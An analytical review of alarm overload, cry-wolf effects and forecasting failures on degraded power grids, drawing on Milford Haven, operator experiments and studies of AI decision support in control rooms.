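The Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, had both worn instruments and excessive alarms when it exploded on 24 July 1994. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists inadequate maintenance of plant and instruments, screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down.

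HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* reports that staff had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours. HSE's investigators counted 275 in the last eleven minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Fewer alarms would have given the operators more time to think, but the screen would still have shown the valve as open.

The explosion prompted HSE to look at alarms more critically, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an industry body, then published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The International Society of Automation issued its standard, ISA 18.2, in 2009 with largely similar numbers. The international standard is IEC 62682, and its second edition, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries*, came out in December 2022. EEMUA revised its guide again in late 2024, and Operations Engineer's *EEMUA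 releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) describes both standards as aligned with it.

The figures in common use, all for a single operator, are these:

| Measure | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Steady operation | One alarm per ten minutes (about 150 a day) is acceptable |
| Upper limit in steady operation | Two per ten minutes (about 300 a day) |
| Probably excessive | Five per ten minutes |
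| First ten minutes after an upset | Fewer than ten is manageable; more than 20 is hard to cope with |
| Alarm flood | Ten in ten minutes |
| Mix of priorities | 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high |

The EEMUA alarm guidance rests on less evidence than its influence suggests. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, traces the guide largely to a survey that Bransby and Jenkinson carried out for HSE. The survey reviewed practice in the chemical and power industries, so it is good evidence of what control rooms were like in the 1990s but weaker evidence of how many alarms a person can handle.

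Atkinson also tested another of the guide's measures, a questionnaire in which operators sort alarms into five categories from "action" to "nuisance". The original survey described the questionnaire's scoring weights as "fairly arbitrary", but later editions of the guide left out the survey's cautions. In a high-fidelity simulator, 13 qualified operators rated the same 28 alarms, and six rated another 23. Agreement was 0.175 for the first set and 0.196 for the second, on a scale where 0 is no agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.67. All 13 operators agreed that one alarm required action, but another received ratings in all five categories.

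Tests have given the alarm rates more support. A consortium of operating companies and automation vendors asked Louisiana State University to check them, and Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports the results. Students on a pipeline simulator responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, and significantly more slowly at 20. *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (2011) describes the design of a later test, in which professional pipeline operators ran six one-hour scenarios at 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. They averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. Thirty alarms in ten minutes leave only 20 seconds for each, so a queue built up, mainly of low-priority alarms. At 19 seconds each, the last 275 alarms at Milford Haven would have taken 87 minutes to handle.

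The benchmarks therefore look cautious for an experienced person who does nothing but answer alarms. They may not be for a dispatcher who is also switching circuits by hand and taking calls from customers, and Chemical Processing warns that alarm rates mean little without the rest of the workload. The professionals were no faster than the students at ten alarms per ten minutes but about twice as fast at 20, so a utility that loses its experienced operators may not notice the difference until the next alarm flood.

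### What the logs contain

Control rooms exceed the benchmarks, but estimates of how much vary. A study of 37 operator consoles found an average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation, while HSE's survey found five. For the power industry, the Energy Institute reports an average of 2,000 alarms a day, against a recommended 144, and a peak of 350 in ten minutes. It credits these figures to Matrikon, a software vendor. They are not quite consistent, because 2,000 alarms a day is nearly 14 per ten minutes, but the same table gives an average of eight.

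Averages can also hide the dangerous periods. Hollifield describes a week that averaged 138 alarms a day, well within the benchmark, but 252 of that week's alarms arrived in two floods totaling 70 minutes. If an operator can handle ten alarms in ten minutes, 182 of those went unexamined.

Alarm priorities often fail to help operators decide which alarms to handle first. Guy's undergraduate dissertation, *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods* (2016), used real company data and found that high priority was assigned five to six times as often as the standards allow. If a third of all alarms are marked urgent, operators can't use that label to decide where to start.

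Grid control rooms came late to alarm management. In 2020, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that works with utilities, issued a prospectus for a $125,000 project to help them. *Improving Distribution Control Center Situational Awareness with New Alarm Management Philosophies* said that distribution control centres had no clear guidance, and that operators were overwhelmed or ignored alarms. Because EPRI was promoting a project, it had a reason to emphasise these problems.

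OG&E's own log is better evidence. *Keeping Up with the Landscape* (Hemmati, Custer and colleagues, 2023) analyses the distribution control centre's alarms from January to May 2023. In January, voltage regulators, which adjust the voltage along a line, produced more than a million alarms, 92.9 per cent of those logged. These alarms switched on and off so fast that they never reached the operators' screens, so using that month's log to measure workload would have overstated it by a factor of about 14.

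The team then looked closely at reclosers, switches that open on a fault and try to close again by themselves. Specialists and senior operators went through the 102 kinds of signal that two types of recloser can send and judged only nine to need action. Applied to the log, their rule gives these monthly counts for the first type:

| 2023 | All alarms | Needing action |
|---|---|---|
| January | 2,728 | 1,069 |
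| February | 15,531 | 1,774 |
| March | 3,736 | 1,237 |
| April | 2,981 | 1,061 |
| May | 184,782 | 1,057 |

The amount of real work hardly changed over the five months, while the number of alarms varied by a factor of almost 70. In May, an operator would have had to pick out the one alarm in 175 that needed action. For the second type, only 1.4 per cent of alarms needed action over the whole period.

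"Needing action" is a category assigned in advance to types of alarm, so an individual alarm in it can still be false, and one outside it can matter in some conditions. OG&E had also not yet built the new screens, so the reductions had not been achieved in practice. Hemmati and colleagues call alarm fatigue a leading contributor to switching errors across the industry, but they measured alarms, not operators' responses to them. OG&E is a modernising utility whose alarms multiplied because it kept adding devices. A degraded utility may have fewer devices, which would reduce alarms, and worse ones, which would increase them. Which effect is larger is unknown without its logs.

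### How people respond when most alarms are false

Psychologists call the loss of response after repeated false alarms the cry-wolf effect. What seems to drive it is the share of alarms that turn out to be true:

share of true alarms = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

The share of alarms that are true depends on the equipment and on how common faults are. Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare enough. In research by Getty and colleagues, people responded quickly when at least 39 per cent of alarms were true and slowly when only 25 per cent were.

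Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran the most informative experiments, with 256 participants in four studies. In the first, 56 students inspected containers of a chemical product while doing arithmetic. For each container, a control system showed a green light or raised an alarm, and the participant had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass. The system caught 80 per cent of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40 per cent of good ones. The researchers kept these rates the same for everyone and varied the share of bad containers, so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of alarms were true. Participants practised with feedback and were told the true figures, but they could not check an alarm.

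In the group where 10 per cent of alarms were true, participants eventually responded to about 16 per cent of them. Of the 35 people in the groups where half the alarms or fewer were true, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 responded to some, and three responded to practically all. In the groups where 70 or 90 per cent of alarms were true, 16 of 21 people responded to almost everything.

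Ignoring the alarms was the best available strategy, not carelessness. If most alarms are false and nobody can tell which, a person who ignores them all makes the most correct decisions and has more time for other work. This holds only when a missed fault is about as bad as a false alarm, as it was under the experiment's payment rules. On a power grid, a missed fault is usually worse.

The second experiment gave 80 students a way to check whether an alarm was true. They could open an image of the container, which took about eight seconds, interrupted the arithmetic, and always gave the right answer. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, most participants checked nearly all of them, and 98 per cent of decisions on alarms were correct. When 70 per cent of alarms were true, only 82 per cent of decisions were correct, because participants stopped checking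 and complied with the alarms. Because checking took time, participants in the groups with mostly unreliable alarms completed about 61 arithmetic orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

In a third experiment, with 60 students, lengthening each check to about 14 seconds changed little, and only three people ignored more than 80 per cent of alarms. A heavier workload did affect the result in the fourth experiment. This fits Bliss and Dunn's earlier finding that extra tasks strengthen the cry-wolf effect.

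In a degraded control room, I think operators' ability to check an alarm matters more than the false-alarm rate. Bad telemetry removes the second reading they could check it against, and short staffing adds to their workload. Hospital wards would make a good comparison, since a nurse can often check a monitor alarm by looking at the patient. From these experiments, I would expect nurses to keep checking until they have too many patients, and to reach that point sooner on an understaffed ward. The experiments tested students in a laboratory, so this prediction needs data from wards.

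*Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, provides some contrary evidence. Participants looked for target alarms that made up 2, 6 or 10 per cent of a stream, with a new alarm every one, four or eight seconds. The speed of the stream affected detection, but the share of targets did not. Spotting a known target is a different task from deciding whether to believe an alarm, so both results can be right. If so, alarm floods and false alarms do different kinds of damage, and a degraded system can have both.

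The same experiments also show how operators respond when there is no alarm. As bad containers became more common, the alarms were right more often, but the reliability of the green light, which meant no alarm, fell from 98 to 41 per cent. At 41 per cent, two of ten participants in the first experiment stopped trusting the green light altogether. In Ohio in 2003, operators trusted the absence of alarms when the alarm program had frozen. Even when the alarm software is working, a degraded system produces more faults for it to miss.

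### A worked example: more alerts and longer checks

In a hypothetical 12-hour shift, a monitoring tool assesses 1,000 conditions, 10 of which are real faults. It flags 90 per cent of the real faults (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 95 per cent of the normal conditions (its specificity). It therefore flags nine real faults and about 50 normal conditions, so 15 per cent of its 59 alerts are true. At five minutes per alert, checking them takes up 41 per cent of one operator's shift.

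Then the system degrades. Faults rise to 5 per cent, and failing sensors lower specificity to 85 per cent. A check now takes ten minutes because the operator has to phone a station instead of reading a second instrument.

| | Maintained | Degraded | Degraded, sensors repaired | Degraded, quick checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real faults | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Specificity | 95% | 85% | 95% | 85% |
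| Alerts | 59 | 188 | 93 | 188 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 15% | 24% | 49% | 24% |
| Minutes per check | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Total checking work, in shifts | 0.41 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Faults with no alert | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The share of alerts that are true has risen from 15 to 24 per cent, but nobody can check them all. An operator with half the shift free for checking would find all nine flagged faults in the maintained system. In the degraded system, the same operator could check 36 alerts and, picking at random, would find about nine of the 50 faults.

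Repairing the sensors and speeding up the checks each halve the work, and both are needed to fit the work into one shift. A second instrument at each station, or someone on site who answers the phone, could therefore help as much as a better detector. Sorting alerts well would also help, because the operator would no longer pick among them at random.

The degraded system averages 2.6 alerts per ten minutes, slightly above the benchmark upper limit for steady operation and far below an alarm flood. Alarm-rate benchmarks would therefore barely show the problem in this example, which is how long each alarm takes to handle. Hollifield makes a related point about a tank with three inlets and three outlets, where a single high-level alarm can have so many causes that an operator might manage only a few such alarms in an hour.

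The arithmetic treats every alert as separate and equally hard to check, but in practice one broken radio link can trigger dozens of alerts, which a good operator will dismiss together. The arithmetic also doesn't account for behaviour. Manzey and colleagues found that people go on checking when a check takes 14 seconds, but a ten-minute check is more than 40 times as long.

### From alarms to recommendations

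An alarm indicates only that something is wrong, whereas an AI recommendation gives the operator a specific action to take. An operator who is too busy to check a dubious alarm will find it easiest to ignore it, but may find it easiest to accept a dubious recommendation. If so, the conditions that produce underreliance on alarms would produce overreliance on AI advice, and alarm research would be a poor guide to how operators respond to that advice.

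The container experiments suggest that the difference is less sharp. Their alarms came with a remedy, a rework button that took a couple of clicks to use. When 70 per cent of alarms were true, most people pressed it nearly every time, even for the false ones. Compliance may depend mainly on how much effort it takes and how serious its consequences are. Accepting a recommendation to cut off 16,000 households has serious consequences, and a dispatcher might well hesitate. A proper test would show people the same faults, with the same error rate, once as bare alarms and once as recommendations. None of the experiments above did this.

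Checking a recommendation also takes more work than checking an alarm, because the operator needs to know whether the condition is real, whether the recommended action will fix it, and what else the action will do. In the worked example, this would raise the ten-minute figure further.

EPRI's aLLarMa lets operators ask questions in plain English about alarms and the state of the network, and a language model explains the results. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), a slide presentation from March 2026, shows the tool finding chattering alarms, counting alarms by hour and picking out voltage alarms. It can give novices long explanations with context and experts short ones. The online demonstration covers a single substation. The tool can run on a laptop with an open-weight model and no internet connection, which is an advantage where links are unreliable. The updates for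 2026 include "basic suggested actions", which extend the tool from summarising alarms to giving advice.

EPRI says the tool keeps operational data separate from the language model and that its built-in guardrails "eliminate hallucinations". The slides contain no error rates or operator trials to support this. The design does help operators check the model's explanation by showing a table of results beside it. But if the tool misreads a question and searches too narrowly, the table and the explanation will agree and both will be incomplete. Guardrails on the language model also cannot correct a stale reading from a failed sensor.

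I would worry most about omissions, because nothing prompts anyone to look for a missing alarm, whereas an invented one sends someone to check for the fault. The problem predates language models. Stanton and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to reduce the number of alarms and concluded that these had worked less well than expected, apparently because they deprived operators of information.

A useful trial of aLLarMa or any similar tool would replay recorded alarm floods, including dropped links and frozen values, and count the important alarms missing from the summary. Someone would have to decide beforehand which alarms were important, but the operators in Atkinson's simulator rarely agreed on that.

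## How forecasting and maintenance models fail on data from degraded grids

An alarm limit applies to the current reading, but a forecast also depends on years of earlier ones. Persistent degradation can therefore harm a forecasting model both in training, when it learns the wrong patterns from distorted records, and in use, when frozen or missing measurements give it the wrong starting point. Some studies using data from Bangladesh, Libya and South Africa report errors of about 2 per cent or less, but few of those figures are good evidence of how a model would perform while a grid is getting worse.

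### Censored demand

During load shedding, meters record the power customers received, which is less than they wanted by an unknown amount. Statisticians call such data censored. Economic Consulting Associates' *Coping with load shedding when forecasting power demand* (2020), a consultancy paper, warns that this censoring makes planners underestimate future demand, and that practical guides to forecasting have largely overlooked the problem.

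Suppose that customers want 1,000 MW every evening and the utility sheds 200 MW on three evenings of five. The meters record 800 MW on those three evenings and 1,000 MW on the other two:

recorded mean = (3 × 800 + 2 × 1,000) ÷ 5 = 880 MW

A model fitted to this record forecasts 880 MW, so a utility that relies on it plans for 120 MW too little. Collecting more data does not help, because the mean over five years of such evenings is the same.

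When supply returns, the record overstates normal demand. Refrigerators, heaters and air conditioners usually switch on at different times, but after an outage they start together. Engineers call this surge cold load pick-up, and *Local Cold Load Pick-up Estimation Using Customer Energy Consumption Measurements* (2024) proposes a way to forecast it from customers' meters. *Learning to Mitigate Post-Outage Load Surges* (2025) finds that the size of the surge depends heavily on the equipment and the weather. With heat pumps at 30 per cent adoption, the surge ratio passed 1.4 after a six-hour outage in cool conditions, but stayed below 0.1 when the temperature was above 15 °C. With electric cars, a ratio of 0.30 typically required adoption above 25 per cent and an outage of at least three to four hours that ended in the evening.

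Those figures may not fit a warm country with few heat pumps, and measurements from grids that rotate cuts every day appear to be lacking. Such measurements would also be hard to make. *A Data-Driven Framework for Assessing Cold Load Pick-up Demand in Service Restoration* (2018) divides the load at restoration by an estimate of what it would have been without the outage, and a utility that sheds load chronically lacks that estimate.

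The load record of a circuit on Ciego de Ávila's old blackout rota would alternate between zero and a surge. A model trained on that record could learn the rota as if it were the customers' habit. When the dispatcher changed the rota, the forecast would fail even though customers wanted the same power as before.

### When advice shapes the next training data

In the worked example, suppose the utility trusts the forecast and starts only enough generation for 880 MW. It then sheds 120 MW every evening and the meters record 880 MW, so checking the forecast against the record shows no error. If breakdowns later reduce supply to 800 MW on two evenings of five, the recorded mean falls to 848 MW, and the next forecast starts from that figure.

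Retailers have the same problem when they order according to past sales. A shop that runs out of stock records low sales and orders less next time. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) calls these "spiral-down effects". In its simulation of a stock policy, a forecast that corrected for the missing sales reduced lost sales even with less money invested in stock.

This version of the loop requires a forecast that influences how much power the utility supplies. It would matter little in a shortage as deep as Cuba's, where the utility presumably runs every unit that works. The danger there is in how a tool distributes the cuts. *Machine Learning for Campus Energy Resilience* (2025) describes a scheme for the University of Lagos that sorts buildings into three groups by demand and uses forecasts for each group to target load shedding. Under such a scheme, a building that often loses power will show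 low consumption. Unless someone marks the hours when its power was off, the software may treat it as a low-demand building and recommend cutting its power again.

That loop is a risk in the design, not a finding from Lagos, and no study here measured one on a power grid. A dispatcher would struggle to catch it because the recommendation and the consumption records would agree. The people in the building would know better, but their complaints don't normally reach the training data.

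### Gaps that coincide with outages

Forecasters routinely fill gaps before training a model. *Load Forecasting in the Era of Smart Grids* (2025) gives a common rule, which replaces a missing value with the average for the same hour on the days before and after:

L(d, t) = [L(d − 1, t) + L(d + 1, t)] ÷ 2

Here L is the load, d the day and t the hour. The rule works well when gaps are random, such as when a radio link fails for an hour. On a degraded grid, the outage that cuts off customers may also cut off the meter or its link. If Tuesday's 19:00 reading is missing and the utility shed load at that hour on Monday and Wednesday, the rule fills in 800 MW when customers wanted 1,000. If the utility shed nothing on those two days, the rule fills in 1,000 MW, which is a fair estimate of Tuesday's demand but wrong as a record of supply, since customers may have received far less. Someone who later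 opens the completed data set cannot tell which values were measured.

Another approach is to discard the affected periods. *Estimating Latent Demand of Shared Mobility through Censored Gaussian Processes* (2020), a paper on shared transport, warns that discarding and averaging can both fail when very many observations are censored. Discarding the affected periods would have removed almost all of South Africa's data for 2023.

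The most extreme case of missing data comes from a university campus in Dhaka with its own power plant. In *Load Forecasting on a Highly Sparse Electrical Load Dataset Using Gaussian Interpolation*, Biswas, Faisal and colleagues (2025) used hourly loads from 2015, 2016, 2021 and 2022, of which about 62 per cent were missing. They attribute the missing years between 2016 and 2021 to the pandemic and the poor condition of manual records, so the study tests the effects of poor record-keeping more than those of load shedding. They filled each gap with a random draw from a normal distribution fitted to the known values for that hour, although the data had failed a statistical test for normality.

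Biswas and colleagues' best model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network designed for sequences. Its forecasts were wrong by 10.67 per cent on average, against 1.55 per cent for the same kind of model on load data from Dayton in the United States. Missing data may not explain the whole difference, because the load of a campus that uses less than 2 MW probably fluctuates more than that of a large service area. Biswas and colleagues also filled the gaps before setting aside the test data, so some of the "actual" values in the test were random draws that no model could have predicted.

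Gaps in the data also affect forecasts after training. The campus model uses the previous 64 hours to forecast the next one, so a single wrong reading stays among its inputs for 64 forecasts. A model that relies heavily on the last reading will tend to forecast little change when that reading freezes, and a flat forecast can look reassuring. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether operators notice the problem.

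### Failure records from younger equipment

A maintenance model uses records of earlier failures to estimate a machine's chance of failure from factors such as its age, running hours and vibration. Those records may come from years when the utility still overhauled equipment on time.

As a hypothetical example, a water company overhauls each of its 40 pumps every two years, and 5 per cent of them fail each year. It then stretches the interval to four years, and the failure rate rises to 15 per cent. A model trained on the old records predicts two failures a year, but the company has six. No pump in the training data had run for more than two years since its last overhaul, so the model could not learn what happens in the third and fourth years. Its ranking of pumps by risk of failure may still be useful if they all deteriorate alike, but it will also be wrong if postponed work harms one type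 more than the others.

Grid conditions in South Africa can change quickly. Eskom's unplanned outages averaged 11,863 MW in March and April 2021 and 13,793 MW in the same months of 2022, a 16 per cent rise (Sivhugwana and Ranganai, 2025, *Short-Term Forecasting of Unplanned Power Outages Using Machine Learning Algorithms*).

In *Classification prediction of load losses in power stations*, Boshoma, Akinola and Olukanmi trained a combination of models to label losses of output at six Eskom power stations as planned or unplanned. Their records of individual losses ran from April 2017 to March 2022, with about 48,000 used for training and another 16,070 for testing.

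Boshoma and colleagues' model classified 96 per cent of the test records correctly, but 98.5 per cent of those records were unplanned, so a program that always answered "unplanned" would have scored higher. On balanced accuracy, a fairer measure that gives both categories equal weight, the model scored 0.88, against 0.5 for the constant answer. The most influential inputs included the size of the loss and how long it lasted. Engineers don't know the duration until the loss is over, so the model mainly sorts past events. Boshoma and colleagues recommend it for choosing which plants to repair before they fail, but their test does not support that use.

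Their account of cleaning the data is more useful for a degraded utility. Operators had typed causes as free text, so the same equipment appeared as "feeder", "fdr" and "feeeder", and "out of commission" had several abbreviations. Outage labels can also depend on staffing. Eskom counts an outage as planned only if staff schedule it at least four weeks ahead. If a short-staffed station starts scheduling repairs three weeks ahead, the same job moves from planned to unplanned, and a model may treat the new label as a change in the equipment.

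### Forecasts from real and simulated outages

*Data-driven Insights for Informed Decision-Making* (Agaal, Essgaer and colleagues, 2025) forecasts daily load, generation and deficit in Benghazi, Libya, using real data from 2019, when load shedding was frequent, and 2023, when supply was fairly stable. For load, it reports an average error of 12.5 per cent for a standard statistical model and 0.006 per cent for an LSTM, or about 0.1 megawatt-hours on a typical load of more than 1,400. No real forecast of a city's demand could be that accurate, so the evaluation probably contains a mistake, perhaps because the model had access to the test values.

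A dispatcher planning cuts most needs to know the deficit, which was the hardest quantity to forecast. At least half of the days had no deficit, but the largest deficit was 785 megawatt-hours. The conventional statistical models mostly predicted deficits near zero and missed the large ones. The LSTM's reported error was 5.18 per cent, yet Agaal and colleagues concluded that it could not forecast the deficits of 2024 and 2025 accurately. They had filled gaps in the data with straight lines and smoothed out extreme values, which may have made this harder. On a grid with shortages, some of those extremes are the events operators need to foresee.

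Sivhugwana and Ranganai combined several models to forecast Eskom's hourly unplanned outages. In five two-month windows, their average error ranged from 1.3 to 2.2 per cent, against 5.5 to 19.3 per cent for a naive forecast. Each window had its own training and test data, so the combined model was never tested on the 16 per cent rise in outages between the two autumns. The reported errors may also be too low, because the researchers fitted one component to the whole window and broke its errors down into smoother patterns before separating the test hours. This could have passed information about those hours to the final model. Even so, the model tended to underestimate outages in four of the five windows, which is more dangerous than overestimating them for an operator counting on available plant.

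In *Real-time electricity load forecasting in South Africa using SOM-enriched deep learning ensembles*, Makatjane, Sigauke and colleagues report an average error of 2.20 per cent in forecasting South African demand. Their method sorts past hours into groups with similar patterns and trains models on each group. The forecasts were less accurate for groups of hours with irregular demand, and load shedding would probably make such hours more common.

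The only test with simulated outages forecast the output of a 10-kilowatt rooftop solar system in Dhaka. In *Transfer Learning with Conformalized Quantile Regression for Solar PV Forecasting*, Abdullah and Faruk (2026) calculated the system's hourly output from 2023 weather data. They then deleted hours at random, using probabilities based on national load-shedding statistics, which removed about a third of the afternoon readings. An LSTM trained on one month of the remaining data had a typical error of 0.659 kilowatts, slightly worse than repeating the previous day's output. With three months of data, the error fell to 0.488 kilowatts.

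| Test | Outages or gaps | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benghazi load and deficit, Agaal and colleagues | Real outages | 2019 and January–April 2023 | May–December 2023 |
| Eskom unplanned outages, Sivhugwana and Ranganai | Real outages | 80% of each two-month window | The other 20% |
| Eskom plant losses, Boshoma and colleagues | Real outages | Random 75% of 2017–2022 records | The other 25% |
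| Dhaka campus load, Biswas and colleagues | Real gaps, mainly from lost records | 66% of the filled data | Part of the rest |
| Dhaka solar output, Abdullah and Faruk | Simulated gaps | One or three months to November 2023, with gaps | December 2023, without gaps |

None of these tests trained a model on stable years and tested it on unstable ones. The Benghazi test comes closest, but it ran in the opposite direction, with most of its training data from the unstable year and all its test data from the stable one. Researchers could run the missing test with little effort by training on Benghazi's 2023 data and testing on 2019, or by training on Eskom's outages in autumn 2021 and testing on autumn 2022. Until someone does this, a utility entering a shortage has no measured figure for how much accuracy its model will lose.

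### Rebuilding the missing demand

The simplest fix for the data is to record when the utility cut each circuit and by how much. In the worked example, adding 200 MW back on three evenings restores the correct mean of 1,000 MW. But the size of a cut is uncertain. Eskom's published figure for load shedding is an estimate of the demand it removed, and a dispatcher who switches circuits by hand may not log the exact time of every switch.

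A utility that knows only when it cut supply can still treat the data from those hours differently. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (2025) does this with shop data, using recorded sales when a product is in stock and a model's estimate of demand when it is out of stock. *A new load forecasting model considering planned load shedding effect* (2019) applies a related idea to a feeder in Najaf, Iraq, estimating its load without shedding and under different shedding programmes.

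Heggie (2019), in *Modelling power systems in a long-term power shortage*, argues that conventional forecasting cannot be used under chronic load shedding, because the recorded load depends on both hidden demand and the operator's decisions. Heggie instead uses a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of a hidden quantity. The filter corrects the estimate with each new measurement and carries it forward with more uncertainty when a measurement is missing. Heggie reports accurate forecasts on data from a Nigerian distribution company.

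In the same thesis's computer experiments on load shedding, planning further ahead had no practical advantage over considering only immediate costs and benefits. This is encouraging for oversight because a dispatcher could check a short-sighted rule much more easily than a plan that depends on forecasts for the whole evening.

All these methods need some evidence of what customers would have used. For Texas in February 2021, *How Much Demand Flexibility Could Have Spared Texas from the 2021 Outage?* (2022) used the forecast from seven days earlier as a stand-in for demand. That is reasonable for a grid with a long normal history, but in a chronic shortage the earlier forecast may already contain the error. Economic Consulting Associates suggest extending the visible part of the annual demand curve upwards, but only if the missing part is small. In Cuba, most of the curve for the worst days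 would be guesswork. The consultants also suggest estimating appliance use from surveys, which avoids the censored record but depends on good household data.

Some statistical methods keep censored readings instead of replacing them. *Kernel-smoothed conditional quantiles of randomly censored functional stationary ergodic data* (2013) uses one such method to predict a range for a customer's peak demand. As the title indicates, it assumes random censoring, but utilities shed load mostly when demand is high.

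### Borrowed data and error bands

Transfer learning trains a model on plentiful data from elsewhere, then adjusts it with the few local records. Abdullah and Faruk started with about 17 years of solar measurements from Alice Springs, Australia. This cut the one-month error in Dhaka from 0.659 to 0.503 kilowatts and the three-month error from 0.488 to 0.421. They ran no comparison without the simulated gaps, so the result shows that borrowed data helps when local data is scarce, but not how much of the error caused by outages it removes. The method might work less well for demand, because sunlight follows similar physics in both places but customers in Alice Springs do not live with Dhaka's scheduled outages.

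A conformal interval adds an error band with a coverage guarantee. The researchers' version works in four steps:

1. They set aside some past cases that the model did not use in training.
2. For each case, the model gives a low and a high estimate, and they measure how far the actual value fell outside that range. The score is negative if it fell inside.
3. They sort the scores and, for 90 per cent coverage, take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, where n is the number of cases. With 99 cases, it is the 90th smallest.
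4. They widen each future range by that amount at both ends.

The new value then falls inside the band at least 90 per cent of the time, however poor the model is. This guarantee assumes that the set-aside cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning they could swap places without changing the probabilities. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If the set-aside cases come from a year with fewer breakdowns, the model's errors on them are too small, which makes the band too narrow.

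In Dhaka, the set-aside cases had gaps, unlike the test month. With three months of data, the model trained only on local data produced a band that covered 84.2 per cent of the actual values, short of its 90 per cent target. The model that started with Australian data reached 94.3 per cent with a narrower band, 1.98 kilowatts wide instead of 2.31. With one month of data, both models' bands covered more than 98 per cent, but they were 6.8 and 8.5 kilowatts wide on a 10-kilowatt system, too wide to help anyone decide when to start a diesel generator.

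The cause of the shortfall is less clear. Abdullah and Faruk attribute it to missing afternoon data in one place and to the early mornings in another. But their hourly figures show full coverage from 13:00 to 16:00, despite the many gaps in those hours, and only about 15 of the 114 misses between 06:00 and 09:00, so most must have come at other times. The 90 per cent guarantee is an average over all hours, so a band can be reliable in the afternoon and poor when an operator most needs it.

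Censored demand causes a different failure, because the guarantee applies to the recorded value. Once the utility in the worked example plans for 880 MW and records 880 MW every evening, the past errors are all zero. The band shrinks to a single number that matches the record every evening but excludes the 1,000 MW that customers want. An operator would see a forecast with no uncertainty and have no reason to question it.

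Abdullah and Faruk propose recalibrating the band continually as new results arrive. This could help when conditions change gradually, and a band that suddenly widens could prompt a utility to withdraw the advice. But recalibration needs the actual outcomes of recent forecasts. When telemetry fails, those outcomes arrive late or not at all, and a log of power cuts may be the only evidence of demand that the utility did not supply.

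## Experiments on how people use AI advice when instruments or models are unreliable

Experiments can measure how often operators catch a frozen reading or an overconfident forecast that the software has missed. The experiments described here use simulated chemical plants, nuclear control rooms and online tasks, so their results need some adjustment before they apply to a power grid or a water network.

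### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, gave 92 volunteers control of a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and some were staff who knew the process. Their average age was 25. The researchers split them into four equal groups with increasing levels of support:

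| Group | Non-critical alarms filtered out | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | On paper | No |
| 2 | Yes | On paper | No |
| 3 | Yes | On screen | No |
| 4 | Yes | On screen | Yes |

The AI system detected a fault early, warned of its consequences and gave recovery steps, shortened to fit the current state of the plant. Every participant faced three faults. In the pressure fault, the automatic control on the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the nitrogen fault, the main supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a slow-starting backup while adjusting a pump. Only a field operator could repair the cooling fault. Until the repair, the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during an alarm flood.

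Groups 3 and 4 differed only in whether they received AI advice. In the pressure and nitrogen faults, people with the advice reacted sooner, recovered sooner and had fewer alarms. In the nitrogen fault, they also set the pump more accurately and kept the tank in a safer state. In the cooling fault, people with the advice acknowledged more alarms, which was the only statistically significant difference. Error rates with and without the advice did not differ significantly in any of the three faults.

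Amazu and colleagues also report better "overall performance" with AI in the two simpler faults. But they graded performance by recovery time, so this is the same gain in speed. Speed may not have made the plant safer, because a participant's reaction time did not help predict errors. The number of alarms and the type of fault predicted errors best.

The experiment could easily have missed a real effect on errors. Nearly everyone handled the pressure fault, which left little room for improvement. Most people failed to handle the cooling fault, but with 21 people analysed in each group, the comparison could reliably detect only a gap of about 40 percentage points or more.

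Two statistical models of the cooling fault give conflicting estimates of the chance of success:

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The models probably conflict because they handle the groups differently. The Bayesian network treats the groups as four separate categories. The regression has a single coefficient for the group number, so its estimates can only rise or fall steadily from group 1 to group 4, whatever happened in between. The Bayesian estimates are therefore more informative, although the decline from group 2 to group 4 could easily be chance.

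The evidence for filtering alarms is stronger. Group 2 made significantly fewer errors than group 1 in the cooling fault, though this was one of 31 comparisons between the two groups. For a control room that is often close to an alarm flood, cleaning up the alarm list looks like a safer first investment than adding advice to it.

### Mental load before and during a fault

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, measured the mental load on 47 participants in the same simulated plant, in normal operation and after something had gone wrong. All of them had on-screen procedures, and about half also had AI advice. These two conditions match groups 3 and 4 above, so the two papers probably describe many of the same people and should not count as independent evidence.

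The participants wore eye trackers and smartwatches and answered questionnaires. To allow for differences between people, the researchers divided each eye measurement taken during a fault by that person's value from the quiet period before the first critical alarm.

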